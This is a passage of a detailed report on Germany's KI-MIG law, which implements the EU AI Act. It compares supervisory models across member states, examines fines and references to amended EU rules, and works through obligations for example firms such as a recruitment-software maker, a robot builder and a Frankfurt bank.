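| Germany | Federal Network Agency | No fixed total: two main federal supervisors, plus product, state and media authorities | None at federal level, but states may choose theirs | Law in force, July 2026 |
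| Spain | AESIA, a new agency for AI | Seven, plus product authorities | Supervises biometrics and some migration systems | Draft law, March 2025 |
| Denmark | Agency for Digital Government | Three, initially for the bans | One of the three | Law in force, August 2025 |
| Netherlands | Data protection authority, together with the inspectorate for digital infrastructure | Several, including product and financial authorities | Coordinates, and supervises most Annex III uses | Recommendation by the two regulators, November 2024 |
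| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency | Five, including three financial supervisors | None under the AI law, but keeps its data protection powers | Law in force, October 2025 |
| France | Directorate for competition and consumer protection | More than a dozen | Supervises several areas, including biometrics and policing | Government proposal, September 2025 |
| Ireland | A new national AI office, for coordination | 15 | One of the 15 | Authorities named, September 2025 |

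The Spanish, Dutch and French rows describe plans, and a final law can differ from a plan, as the KI-MIG did.

Spreading supervision over many authorities is common among these states. Ireland named 15, and France proposed more than a dozen. Germany has more because of its 16 federal states, but like them it leaves banks to the financial supervisor and products to the authorities that already regulate them. Denmark and Italy, like Germany, give the lead to a body under ministerial oversight. The Danish agency belongs to the central government, and the Italian one answers to the prime minister.

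The three objecting states defend the Act but share no common model from which Germany could have departed. Spain set up a specialised AI agency before the Act was in force, Denmark used its agency for digital administration, and the Dutch regulators wanted the data protection authority to coordinate.

Germany does stand out in its treatment of data protection authorities. Of the other six countries, all but Italy give theirs a share of AI supervision or plan to. The contrast is clearest in policing and migration, where the Spanish and French plans assign at least part of the work to the data protection authority. The German states can still do the same for their own police forces, so the practical difference could be smaller than it appears from the federal law.

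Countries also differ in who supervises AI in courts. The Spanish draft gives this task to the judiciary's governing body, and Denmark gives it to its court administration. In Germany, the president of a regulator for telecoms and energy chairs the chamber that supervises AI in the federal courts. The Spanish and Danish choices protect judges from outside interference, but they may raise the same question under Article 74(8) as the German one.

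Unlike the other six states, Germany is a federation, so its national parliament had to leave the supervision of AI used by regional police forces to authorities it could not choose. This problem comes from Germany's constitution and would have arisen under any AI Act. Monsees and Fuß describe the German law as an attempt to balance coherent supervision, the federal constitutional order and the promotion of innovation.

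Germany was later than Denmark, Italy and Ireland, but delay was common in the EU. The EU gives the fact that national authorities were set up late as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties in the 2026 amendment.

Italy has gone further than Germany in adding national rules on top of the AI Act. Its law of September 2025 contains several that have no counterpart in the KI-MIG. The Italian law makes it a crime, punishable by one to five years in prison, to harm people by spreading deepfakes of them without their consent. It also requires parental consent before children under 14 use AI, and requires lawyers and other professionals to tell clients when they use it.

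### Why the Bundestag could not have exempted industrial AI

Suppose the Bundestag had used the KI-MIG to exempt AI in industrial pressure equipment from the AI Act's high-risk duties. A company in Essen makes boilers for chemical plants, with an AI system that opens a valve when the pressure gets too high. These boilers are in Section A of Annex I of the AI Act, so the high-risk duties will apply to the system from August 2028.

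The German exemption would not have helped the company. Under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a regulation is binding in its entirety and applies directly in all member states. The European Court of Justice held in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that national law cannot override EU law. In *Simmenthal* (1978) it added that a national court must disregard a conflicting national rule without waiting for parliament to repeal it, and in *Fratelli Costanzo* (1989) it extended this duty to administrative authorities.

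A state inspector examining the boiler would therefore have had to apply the AI Act and ignore the exemption. The Commission could have taken Germany to the Court, which can order a member state that does not comply with a judgment to pay a lump sum or daily penalties. The exemption would also have been of little commercial use. Manufacturers that export would have had to comply anyway, because a boiler that did not meet the Act's requirements could not lawfully be sold in France or Poland.

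The Act leaves member states some choices about its substance, but these mostly allow stricter rules. States cannot relax its rules for manufacturers. Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Article 5(5) lets each state decide whether its police may use live face recognition within the Act's limits, and restrict the practice further. Article 26(10) also allows stricter national laws on searching existing recordings. The KI-MIG uses none of these options.

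The remaining way for Germany to depart from the EU approach is lenient enforcement. The government decides how many posts the Federal Network Agency gets, the states decide how many inspectors they employ, and the authorities have discretion over fines. A government that wanted to spare its industry could keep these authorities small. This would breach EU law if it left the rules without effective supervision, but the Commission would find such a breach much harder to prove than a written exemption.

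Delay has already had a similar effect. Germany missed the EU's deadline, so for almost a year no German supervisor was formally responsible for enforcing the Act's bans. The bans still bound companies, but a company that broke them faced little risk of action by a German AI supervisor. There is no sign that the government was late in order to protect anyone.

So anyone who wanted to change the duties for industrial AI had to do it in Brussels, as Merz tried to. His campaign then changed the KI-MIG too, because several of its sections depend on the contents of the AI Act's annexes.

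### How the move of machinery affects the KI-MIG

Because the EU amendment entered into force two days before the German law, the KI-MIG has never applied alongside the original AI Act.

Section 2(2) of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, gives AI supervision to the authorities responsible for the products in Annex I, Section A of the AI Act. It does not specify a version of that list, so the amendment that removed machinery from Section A also ended the machinery inspectors' role under the AI Act, without any change to the German text.

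The same inspectors remain responsible for the Stuttgart company's robot arm, but they now act under machinery law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) analysed the EU deal in May and concluded that it clearly shifts the focus for industrial AI toward product safety law.

The inspectors do not supervise all the AI in a machine, however. The amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act removes from the Act's direct reach only AI that is high-risk because of its role in the machine. Suppose the robot also has a chatbot that answers technicians' maintenance questions. The chatbot has no safety function, so it is not high-risk, but the company must still make sure that technicians know they are talking to a machine. If the AI Act had not been amended, section 2(2) of the German law would have left enforcement of this duty to the machinery inspectors too, because it covers every AI system connected with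 a Section A product. Enforcement now appears to fall to the Federal Network Agency, which supervises whatever the German law does not assign to another authority.

The government had wanted one authority for each product. The EU amendment undoes part of that plan for machinery, because state inspectors check the camera that stops the robot and the agency checks the chatbot. The Bundesrat had argued for moving AI supervision to the agency, but it wanted the agency to take the difficult cases as well. Under the new division, the states keep the robot's safety system, which needs the most expertise to inspect and probably costs the most.

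Section 3 refers to Section A in the same way, which affects the approval that testing companies need. A company that wants to certify lifts with high-risk AI needs approval under the AI Act, but to certify robots it now needs approval only under machinery law.

Sections 5 and 7(3) did need changes, which the Bundestag made in June. Section 5 now names the Machinery Regulation separately, so machinery inspectors can still ask the coordination centre for help. The committee expected them to need that help once the Commission had added its AI requirements.

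The help is limited, because the centre's recommendations for inspections are meant to promote uniform application of the AI Act, and section 5 does not mention the Machinery Regulation in that context. The law also describes the federal-state committee as a forum for the AI Act's supervisors. Many machinery inspectors will probably take part in the committee anyway, because the same state offices often supervise lifts or pressure equipment. But if Bavaria and Saxony disagree about the training data for a robot, no section of the KI-MIG explicitly gives anyone the task of working toward a common answer.

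Under Section 7(3), the Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health provides specialist knowledge on AI in certain products. The government's bill identified these products by their numbers in Section A, where machinery was number 1. The committee deleted that number and added the Machinery Regulation by name. Section 7(3) still refers to lifts, pressure equipment and several other products by number.

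This drafting could cause problems if the EU moves more product laws to Section B. If it moved pressure equipment there, section 2(2) would adjust automatically and the inspectors would lose their role under the AI Act. But section 7(3) would refer to an entry that no longer existed, and section 5 would not entitle the inspectors to the centre's help. The Bundestag would have to amend both sections for each transfer.

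### Fines for breaching the 2024 version of the Act

Section 15 sets the German fines, of up to 50,000 euros, for breaches of the AI Act "in the version of 13 June 2024". The committee adapted sections 5, 7(3) and 14 to the EU amendment but left this date unchanged, so the reference was out of date when the law entered into force.

There is a constitutional reason for such dates. Article 103(2) of the German constitution allows punishment, including administrative fines, only for conduct that the law defined in advance. If a German statute punished breaches of whichever version of an EU regulation applied at the time, the EU could change what is punishable in Germany without a decision by the Bundestag. The Federal Constitutional Court has been strict about this kind of reference. In 2016, it struck down a penalty in the beef labelling law because the law let a ministry decide which breaches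 of EU rules were crimes. A fixed date avoids the problem, but parliament has to update it whenever the EU rules change.

The effect differs for the four groups of duties in section 15:

| Duty | What has changed since June 2024 | Likely effect on German fines |
|---|---|---|
| Providers give authorities documents and logs (Article 21) | Same wording, but postponed and no longer applicable to safety AI in machinery | None before December 2027, or August 2028 for products |
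| Some deployers assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Postponed, and deployers may now refer to parts of their data protection assessment | None before December 2027, and then under the easier rule |
| Certification bodies report refused or withdrawn certificates (Article 45) | Nothing | Possible now |
| Deployers explain decisions (Article 86) | The rules that define a high-risk system are postponed | Probably none before December 2027 |

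The robot is the clearest example of the problem. Under the 2024 version of the Act, its camera system was high-risk and Article 21 applied to it, but under the current version Article 21 does not. If the Stuttgart company refused in September 2028 to give an authority documents about the system, section 15, read literally, would allow a fine for breaching a duty that the EU has removed for that system.

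A German precedent gives this reading some support. In July 2016, new German penalties for market abuse referred to an EU regulation one day before its main rules applied. Defendants argued that nothing had been punishable on that day. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2017 because the German reference had made the EU rules applicable for the purpose of punishment. By the same logic, section 15 might keep the 2024 text applicable in Germany.

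The comparison probably fails because the EU and Germany both wanted market abuse to remain punishable without a gap in 2016, whereas in 2026 the EU deliberately removed machinery and postponed the other duties. A German fine for ignoring those duties would contradict the amended regulation. EU regulations take precedence over German law, which is also why a German exemption for industrial AI would have failed. The company could also point to the wording, since it can hardly "breach" a regulation that no longer requires anything of it.

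The same reasoning applies to a bank that assesses how its credit scoring affects fundamental rights. The amended Article 27 allows the bank to cover part of this assessment by referring to its data protection assessment. If the bank does so, an authority should not rely on the different rule in the 2024 version to treat the document as incomplete.

The fixed date causes a different problem when the EU makes a duty stricter. If the EU set a two-week deadline for explaining an AI-assisted decision, a German authority could order a company to meet it but could not fine the company under section 15 for being late, because courts may not extend a penalty beyond its wording. Only the Bundestag can therefore widen the German fines, although changes in EU law can narrow them immediately.

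The much larger fines in Article 99 do not have this problem, because sections 16 and 17 refer to that article without a date. German authorities can therefore impose them for breaches of the ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, although the ban was added after June 2024.

It is unclear how courts will treat section 15. Simmons & Simmons discuss several uncertainties in the law, including how the exclusion of the general rules on fines fits with earlier case law, but do not mention the fixed date. The Bundestag could resolve most of the uncertainty by replacing the date with that of the amended version. If it does this before December 2027, few companies are likely to notice the mistake, because most of the duties in section 15 will not yet apply.

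## What the law means for companies

The AI Act sets almost all of companies' duties and deadlines. The KI-MIG determines which authority they deal with and adds a few small rules that are easy to overlook.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The final text of the *Digital omnibus on AI* and the unchanged parts of the 2024 Act lead to this calendar:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
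| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and a duty to train staff who work with AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for developers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and the Commission's power to fine model developers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that creates sexual images without consent or depictions of child sexual abuse; duty to mark output for generators sold before August 2026 |
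| 2 August 2027 | Rules for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products in Annex I, Section A; AI requirements in machinery law |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The duty concerning staff "AI literacy" applies to every company that uses AI professionally, even if it only subscribes to a chatbot. The amendment weakened this duty in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they have to take measures that support it, without guaranteeing what any particular employee knows. For an office that drafts letters with a chatbot, a short course on the chatbot's typical mistakes could be enough. Neither Article 99 of the AI Act nor section 15 of the KI-MIG lists this duty, so a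 German authority can apparently order a company to comply but cannot fine it for failing to.

Besides chatbots and deepfakes, the transparency duties cover AI-written text that a company publishes to inform the public about a matter of public interest. The company must label such text unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm alert *Digital omnibus on AI* mentions two aids, the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content. Following the code is useful evidence of compliance, but it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

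High-risk systems on the market before the rules apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the amendment's recitals, one unit on the market by then is enough to exempt the whole model. If a manufacturer lawfully sells a single lift with an AI door camera in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model for years without extra certification. This rewards companies that launch early and then change little. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include the university hospital in Leipzig.

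### A maker of recruitment software

The Munich firm has one supervisor under the AI Act, the Federal Network Agency, and so far only a few duties. It has to support its staff's AI literacy, and if the program chats with applicants, the applicants must know they are talking to a machine. The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines extend this ban to job applicants. A feature that rates how enthusiastic a candidate looks in a video interview has therefore been illegal since February 2025.

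From 2 December 2027, the firm has to take these steps before it sells a new program:

1. It manages the program's risks, checks the training data and writes the technical documentation.
2. It checks the documentation and its own quality management system against the Act.
3. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.
4. It registers itself and the program in the EU database.

After the sale, the company has to monitor how the program performs and report serious incidents. No outside body checks the paperwork, so the first outsider to read it may be an official following up a complaint.

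The amendment makes some of this easier for small companies. The Commission must create a short form for the technical documentation, which small mid-caps can use too. Small and medium-sized companies can also simplify parts of their quality management system, but only if they have no partner or linked companies. The Munich firm would lose this second advantage if a large staffing agency bought 30 percent of it. The Commission must also publish a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, which leaves companies three months to use it.

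If the firm built its program on another company's language model, it needs a written agreement with that company about information and technical access. The amendment made breaking this rule punishable in the same way as breaching a provider's main duties. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. A firm that downloads an open model would therefore need an agreement with the model's developer, who may have little reason to sign one.

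Even if the firm's program for sorting applications by job falls outside the high-risk category, the firm must document why before selling the program and register it in the EU database, although the amendment shortened the entry.

Testing for bias has become easier. Data protection law generally forbids companies to process information about ethnic origin or health, but without such data it is hard to find out whether a program disadvantages people with disabilities. The new Article 4a of the AI Act allows companies to use such data for bias testing where it is strictly necessary and artificial or anonymised data would not work. The company must protect the data, keep it from others and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Its customers may run such tests under the same conditions.

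Cybersecurity also requires less duplicate work. If both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act cover the program, meeting the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those of the AI Act, as far as the declaration of conformity covers them. The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk duties.

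Companies that never meant to develop AI can also become providers. Suppose a haulage company decides against the Munich program and asks a general chatbot to rank its applicants. If the chatbot's developer did not intend it for recruitment, the haulage company has given it a new, high-risk purpose. Article 25 of the AI Act then makes the company the provider, and it has to take all four steps itself. The developer does not have to help if it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

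The same question arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Digitalisierung & Recht's *KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, a post on a law firm's blog, describes a telephone agent that xAI introduced in the United States in November 2026. xAI's terms of use make the user solely responsible for the calls. In the EU, the AI Act assigns the roles, so a supplier cannot use its terms to pass its duties as provider to its customers. The terms can still matter, because they help define what the system is for.

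### A machine builder

The Stuttgart company deals with state machinery inspectors for the camera system that stops its robot arm, and with the Federal Network Agency for the maintenance chatbot. The transparency duty for the chatbot has applied since 2 August 2026.

For the camera system, the next date is 20 January 2027, when the new machinery regulation replaces the old directive. Because the system keeps learning, the company must have an independent body examine a sample robot and certify the type, check every robot individually, or approve and monitor the company's quality system. Checking every robot suits custom-built machines better than robots made in large numbers.

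The AI requirements will become part of machinery law by August 2028. The company will then document its training data and risk management in the same technical file as the rest of the robot, and sign one declaration of conformity for the whole robot. It will not have to register the robot in the EU's AI database.

Under machinery law, companies could lose the AI Act's exemption for older models, a disadvantage largely overlooked in the Brussels debate. The Act exempts unchanged models that were on the market before its duties began. Product law normally applies to each unit, so a robot sold in September 2028 has to meet the rules in force that month, even if the company has sold the same model since 2025. Unless the Commission includes a similar exemption in the machinery rules, the robot maker would have to update its old model, while the lift manufacturer could keep selling its own unchanged.

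The robot maker is better off than the lift manufacturer on certification, because the body that certifies its robots needs no approval under the AI Act. Bodies already approved to certify products such as lifts or medical devices can provisionally assess the high-risk AI in them if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment's entry into force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reported that the EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026. It entered into force three days later, so the deadline is 27 January 2028.

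According to the recitals, the provisional power lasts only for those 18 months. It would then end six months before the duties for these products begin, and manufacturers would depend on how quickly the German authorities approve the certification bodies. The TÜV association, whose members certify lifts and many other products, seems to have seen this risk. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026), it welcomed the KI-MIG in July and urged the authorities to set up efficient approval procedures quickly.

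### A bank with several supervisors

A bank in Frankfurt has developed its own credit scoring system and uses several other AI systems. Two authorities share their supervision under the AI Act:

| System | Supervisor of the bank | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring for consumers | BaFin | Yes |
| Credit scoring for companies | BaFin | No, because Annex III covers only natural persons |
| Detection of payment fraud | BaFin | No, because Annex III exempts it |
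| Investment advice chatbot | BaFin | No, but transparency duties apply |
| Recruitment program from Munich | Federal Network Agency | Yes |
| General chatbot for staff | Federal Network Agency | No, unless the bank gives it a high-risk purpose |

For now, the bank mainly has to train its staff and tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. If it is using its credit scoring system before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once it significantly changes the system's design. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as such a change, but correcting errors may not.

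The bank will then have the duties of both a provider and a deployer, because it develops and uses the scoring system. It has to document and register the system, but no outside body has to certify it. As a deployer, it must assess the effect on customers' fundamental rights before the first use, tell applicants that the system helps decide on their loan, and explain the system's role in a refusal if they ask.

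A bank can include the technical documentation required by the AI Act in the documents it already keeps under EU financial law. Following that law's internal governance rules also meets the Act's requirements for a quality management system, except those on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

Other authorities also supervise the bank under other laws. Hesse's data protection authority is responsible for personal data in all six systems, and if the bank is one of the largest, the European Central Bank supervises its financial stability. If an attacker copies customer data and manipulates the scores, the bank normally has 72 hours to report the data breach to the authority in Hesse. If the attack counts as a major IT incident, the bank also has to inform BaFin under the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. Once the high-risk duties apply, it may also have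 to report under the AI Act if the false scores led to discrimination. The KI-MIG requires the authorities to share information, but it does not create a single form for these reports.

### The register, closing a company and BaFin's costs

Section 20 of the KI-MIG, as published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, creates a register of AI systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure. Under Annex III of the EU AI Act, critical infrastructure covers road traffic, important digital networks and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

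Suppose a private grid operator develops an AI system that disconnects overloaded power lines and uses it under its own name. The operator is then a provider, even if it does not think of itself as an AI company, and must register the system before switching it on. If it had bought the system, the supplier would have to register it instead. Only federal public bodies have to register systems that they merely use.

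The entry includes the system's purpose, the data it uses and a basic description of how it works. The Federal Network Agency does not publish this information because it could help an attacker, but the agency can share it with the responsible supervisor and the European Commission.

Section 20 has no start date of its own, but the duty to register probably begins on 2 December 2027, when the rules that define a high-risk system start to apply. These systems belong in the national register instead of the EU database. The AI Act does not specify whether a company that sells the same system in Germany and Austria must register it in both. Neither Article 99 of the AI Act nor section 15 of the KI-MIG seems to provide a fine for a private company that fails to register, although an authority can order it to do so.

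Section 18 matters when a company closes. Providers of high-risk systems must keep the technical documentation, quality management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. If the Munich firm releases its last program in 2029 and closes in 2030, the liquidator must ensure that the authorities can still see these documents in 2039. Section 18 does not regulate who pays for storage, so the firm should set money aside before it distributes its remaining assets.

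The rule also covers the German representatives of providers from outside the EU. The liquidator of a small consultancy that represents an American software company could have the same task. The rule mentions only legal persons, so it appears not to cover a sole trader who closes a business.

Under Article 4 of the law that introduced the KI-MIG, the bank in Frankfurt has to pay BaFin separately for an inspection of its scoring system, and also if BaFin has to ban the system because the bank failed to correct a breach.

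BaFin recovers its remaining AI costs through the annual levies that finance it. The law assigns these costs to either banking and other financial services or insurance, so banks do not pay for the supervision of insurers' AI. A small investment firm that uses no AI may still pay a share, but the amount should be low because the estimated costs of BaFin's AI supervision are small. The KI-MIG has no similar levy for the Federal Network Agency, so the Munich firm does not pay for its own supervision through a levy.

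### Supervision since July 2026

The Bundesnetzagentur has offered companies guidance through its AI Service Desk from the start of its new role. Until December 2027, it can enforce mainly the bans, the transparency duties and the duty to support AI literacy. If an applicant complained today that the Munich program ranked her unfairly, the agency could check whether the program used a banned practice, but it could not yet demand the bias checks that the Act will require.

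Outsiders cannot easily tell how many complaints, investigations, orders and fines there have been. The KI-MIG requires an annual report only from the AI market surveillance chamber, and has no rule on publishing the other supervisors' cases. Article 99 of the AI Act requires Germany to report its fines to the Commission every year, but not to publish them.

The AI Office, by contrast, must publish its decisions on breaches under the new Article 75d, including the company's name and any penalty. Companies studying earlier cases may therefore find more about the Commission's practice than Germany's, unless German authorities publish their decisions voluntarily.

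The Federal Network Agency also has to enforce other new laws, among which Moraht lists the Digital Services Act for online platforms, the Data Act and the rules on political advertising. Routine inspections of ordinary companies therefore seem unlikely in the near future, although a single complaint can still lead to an inspection.

### Whether data protection authorities matter more

In October 2026, Dr. Datenschutz's *KI-Aufsicht für Unternehmen* argued that data protection authorities usually matter more than the Federal Network Agency to companies that use AI. The consultancy behind the blog sells data protection advice and stands to gain from this conclusion, but there is a good case for it.

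Suppose, for example, that the haulage company uses a chatbot only to draft replies to customers' emails. The AI Act requires little of it beyond training its staff. But under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, it needs a legal basis for processing the emails and a contract with the chatbot's supplier, and it must tell its customers about the processing. The GDPR duties already apply in full, and fines for serious breaches can reach 20 million euros or 4 percent of turnover.

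Many companies are in this position. The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of the data protection authorities, expects AI systems to regularly process personal data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bund will Datenschutzaufsicht beim BfDI bündeln*, thinks this is true of almost every AI project.

Existing data protection law also restricts some high-risk uses. In 2023, the European Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the German credit bureau Schufa that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The GDPR generally prohibits such decisions. In 2025, the court added that people can demand an understandable explanation of how such a decision was made. The bank in Frankfurt therefore cannot wait until December 2027 to prepare its explanations.

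Half of companies say data protection hinders their use of AI, according to Bitkom's *Wirtschaft will Entlastung beim Datenschutz* (24 September 2026). Nine out of ten want the GDPR and its supervision reformed, and many complain about the documentation it requires. Bitkom is an association that campaigns for lighter rules. Because its figures concern data protection, they don't show how many companies are ready for the AI Act or which authority matters more to them.

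The argument is much weaker for companies that make AI. Data protection law has no rules on whether a robot arm stops in time. It also applies mainly to whoever processes personal data, which is the hospital in Leipzig when it runs the recruitment program on its own computers. A data protection authority could forbid the hospital to use the program, but it would have to do the same with every other customer, whereas the Federal Network Agency can order the Munich firm to take the program off the German market.

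Dr. Datenschutz is probably right about most companies, because most use AI without developing it. For providers of high-risk systems, the AI supervisor will become at least as important in December 2027. A bank that develops its own credit scoring has to take both seriously.

Companies may also soon have a different data protection authority. Cornelißen reports that on 2 December 2026 the federal cabinet adopted a plan to move the supervision of businesses from the states to the federal data protection commissioner "as completely as possible". The commissioner currently supervises only telecoms and postal companies. The states would still supervise their own public bodies and non-commercial private groups such as clubs. The two-page plan is not yet a law, and the government believes it can pass the reform without the Bundesrat's consent.

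The government wants to simplify data protection for companies, according to dpa-AFX's *Datenschutz für Unternehmen* (2026). Cornelißen notes that the 16 state authorities do not always interpret the GDPR the same way. In *Bündelung der Datenschutzaufsicht* (2026), a press release from the day of the decision, Bitkom welcomed the plan and reported that 93 percent of companies think the supervision needs reform.

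The plan to replace data protection authorities that companies already know seems inconsistent with the government's refusal in spring to centralise the supervision of AI in products. The cases differ in that the state data protection authorities all apply the same law to similar companies and need no specialist knowledge of lifts or toys. But the states' warning about differing interpretations applied to AI too.

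If the reform passes, the Munich firm and the Frankfurt bank will deal with federal authorities for both AI and data protection. The university hospital in Leipzig will stay with Saxon authorities for both.
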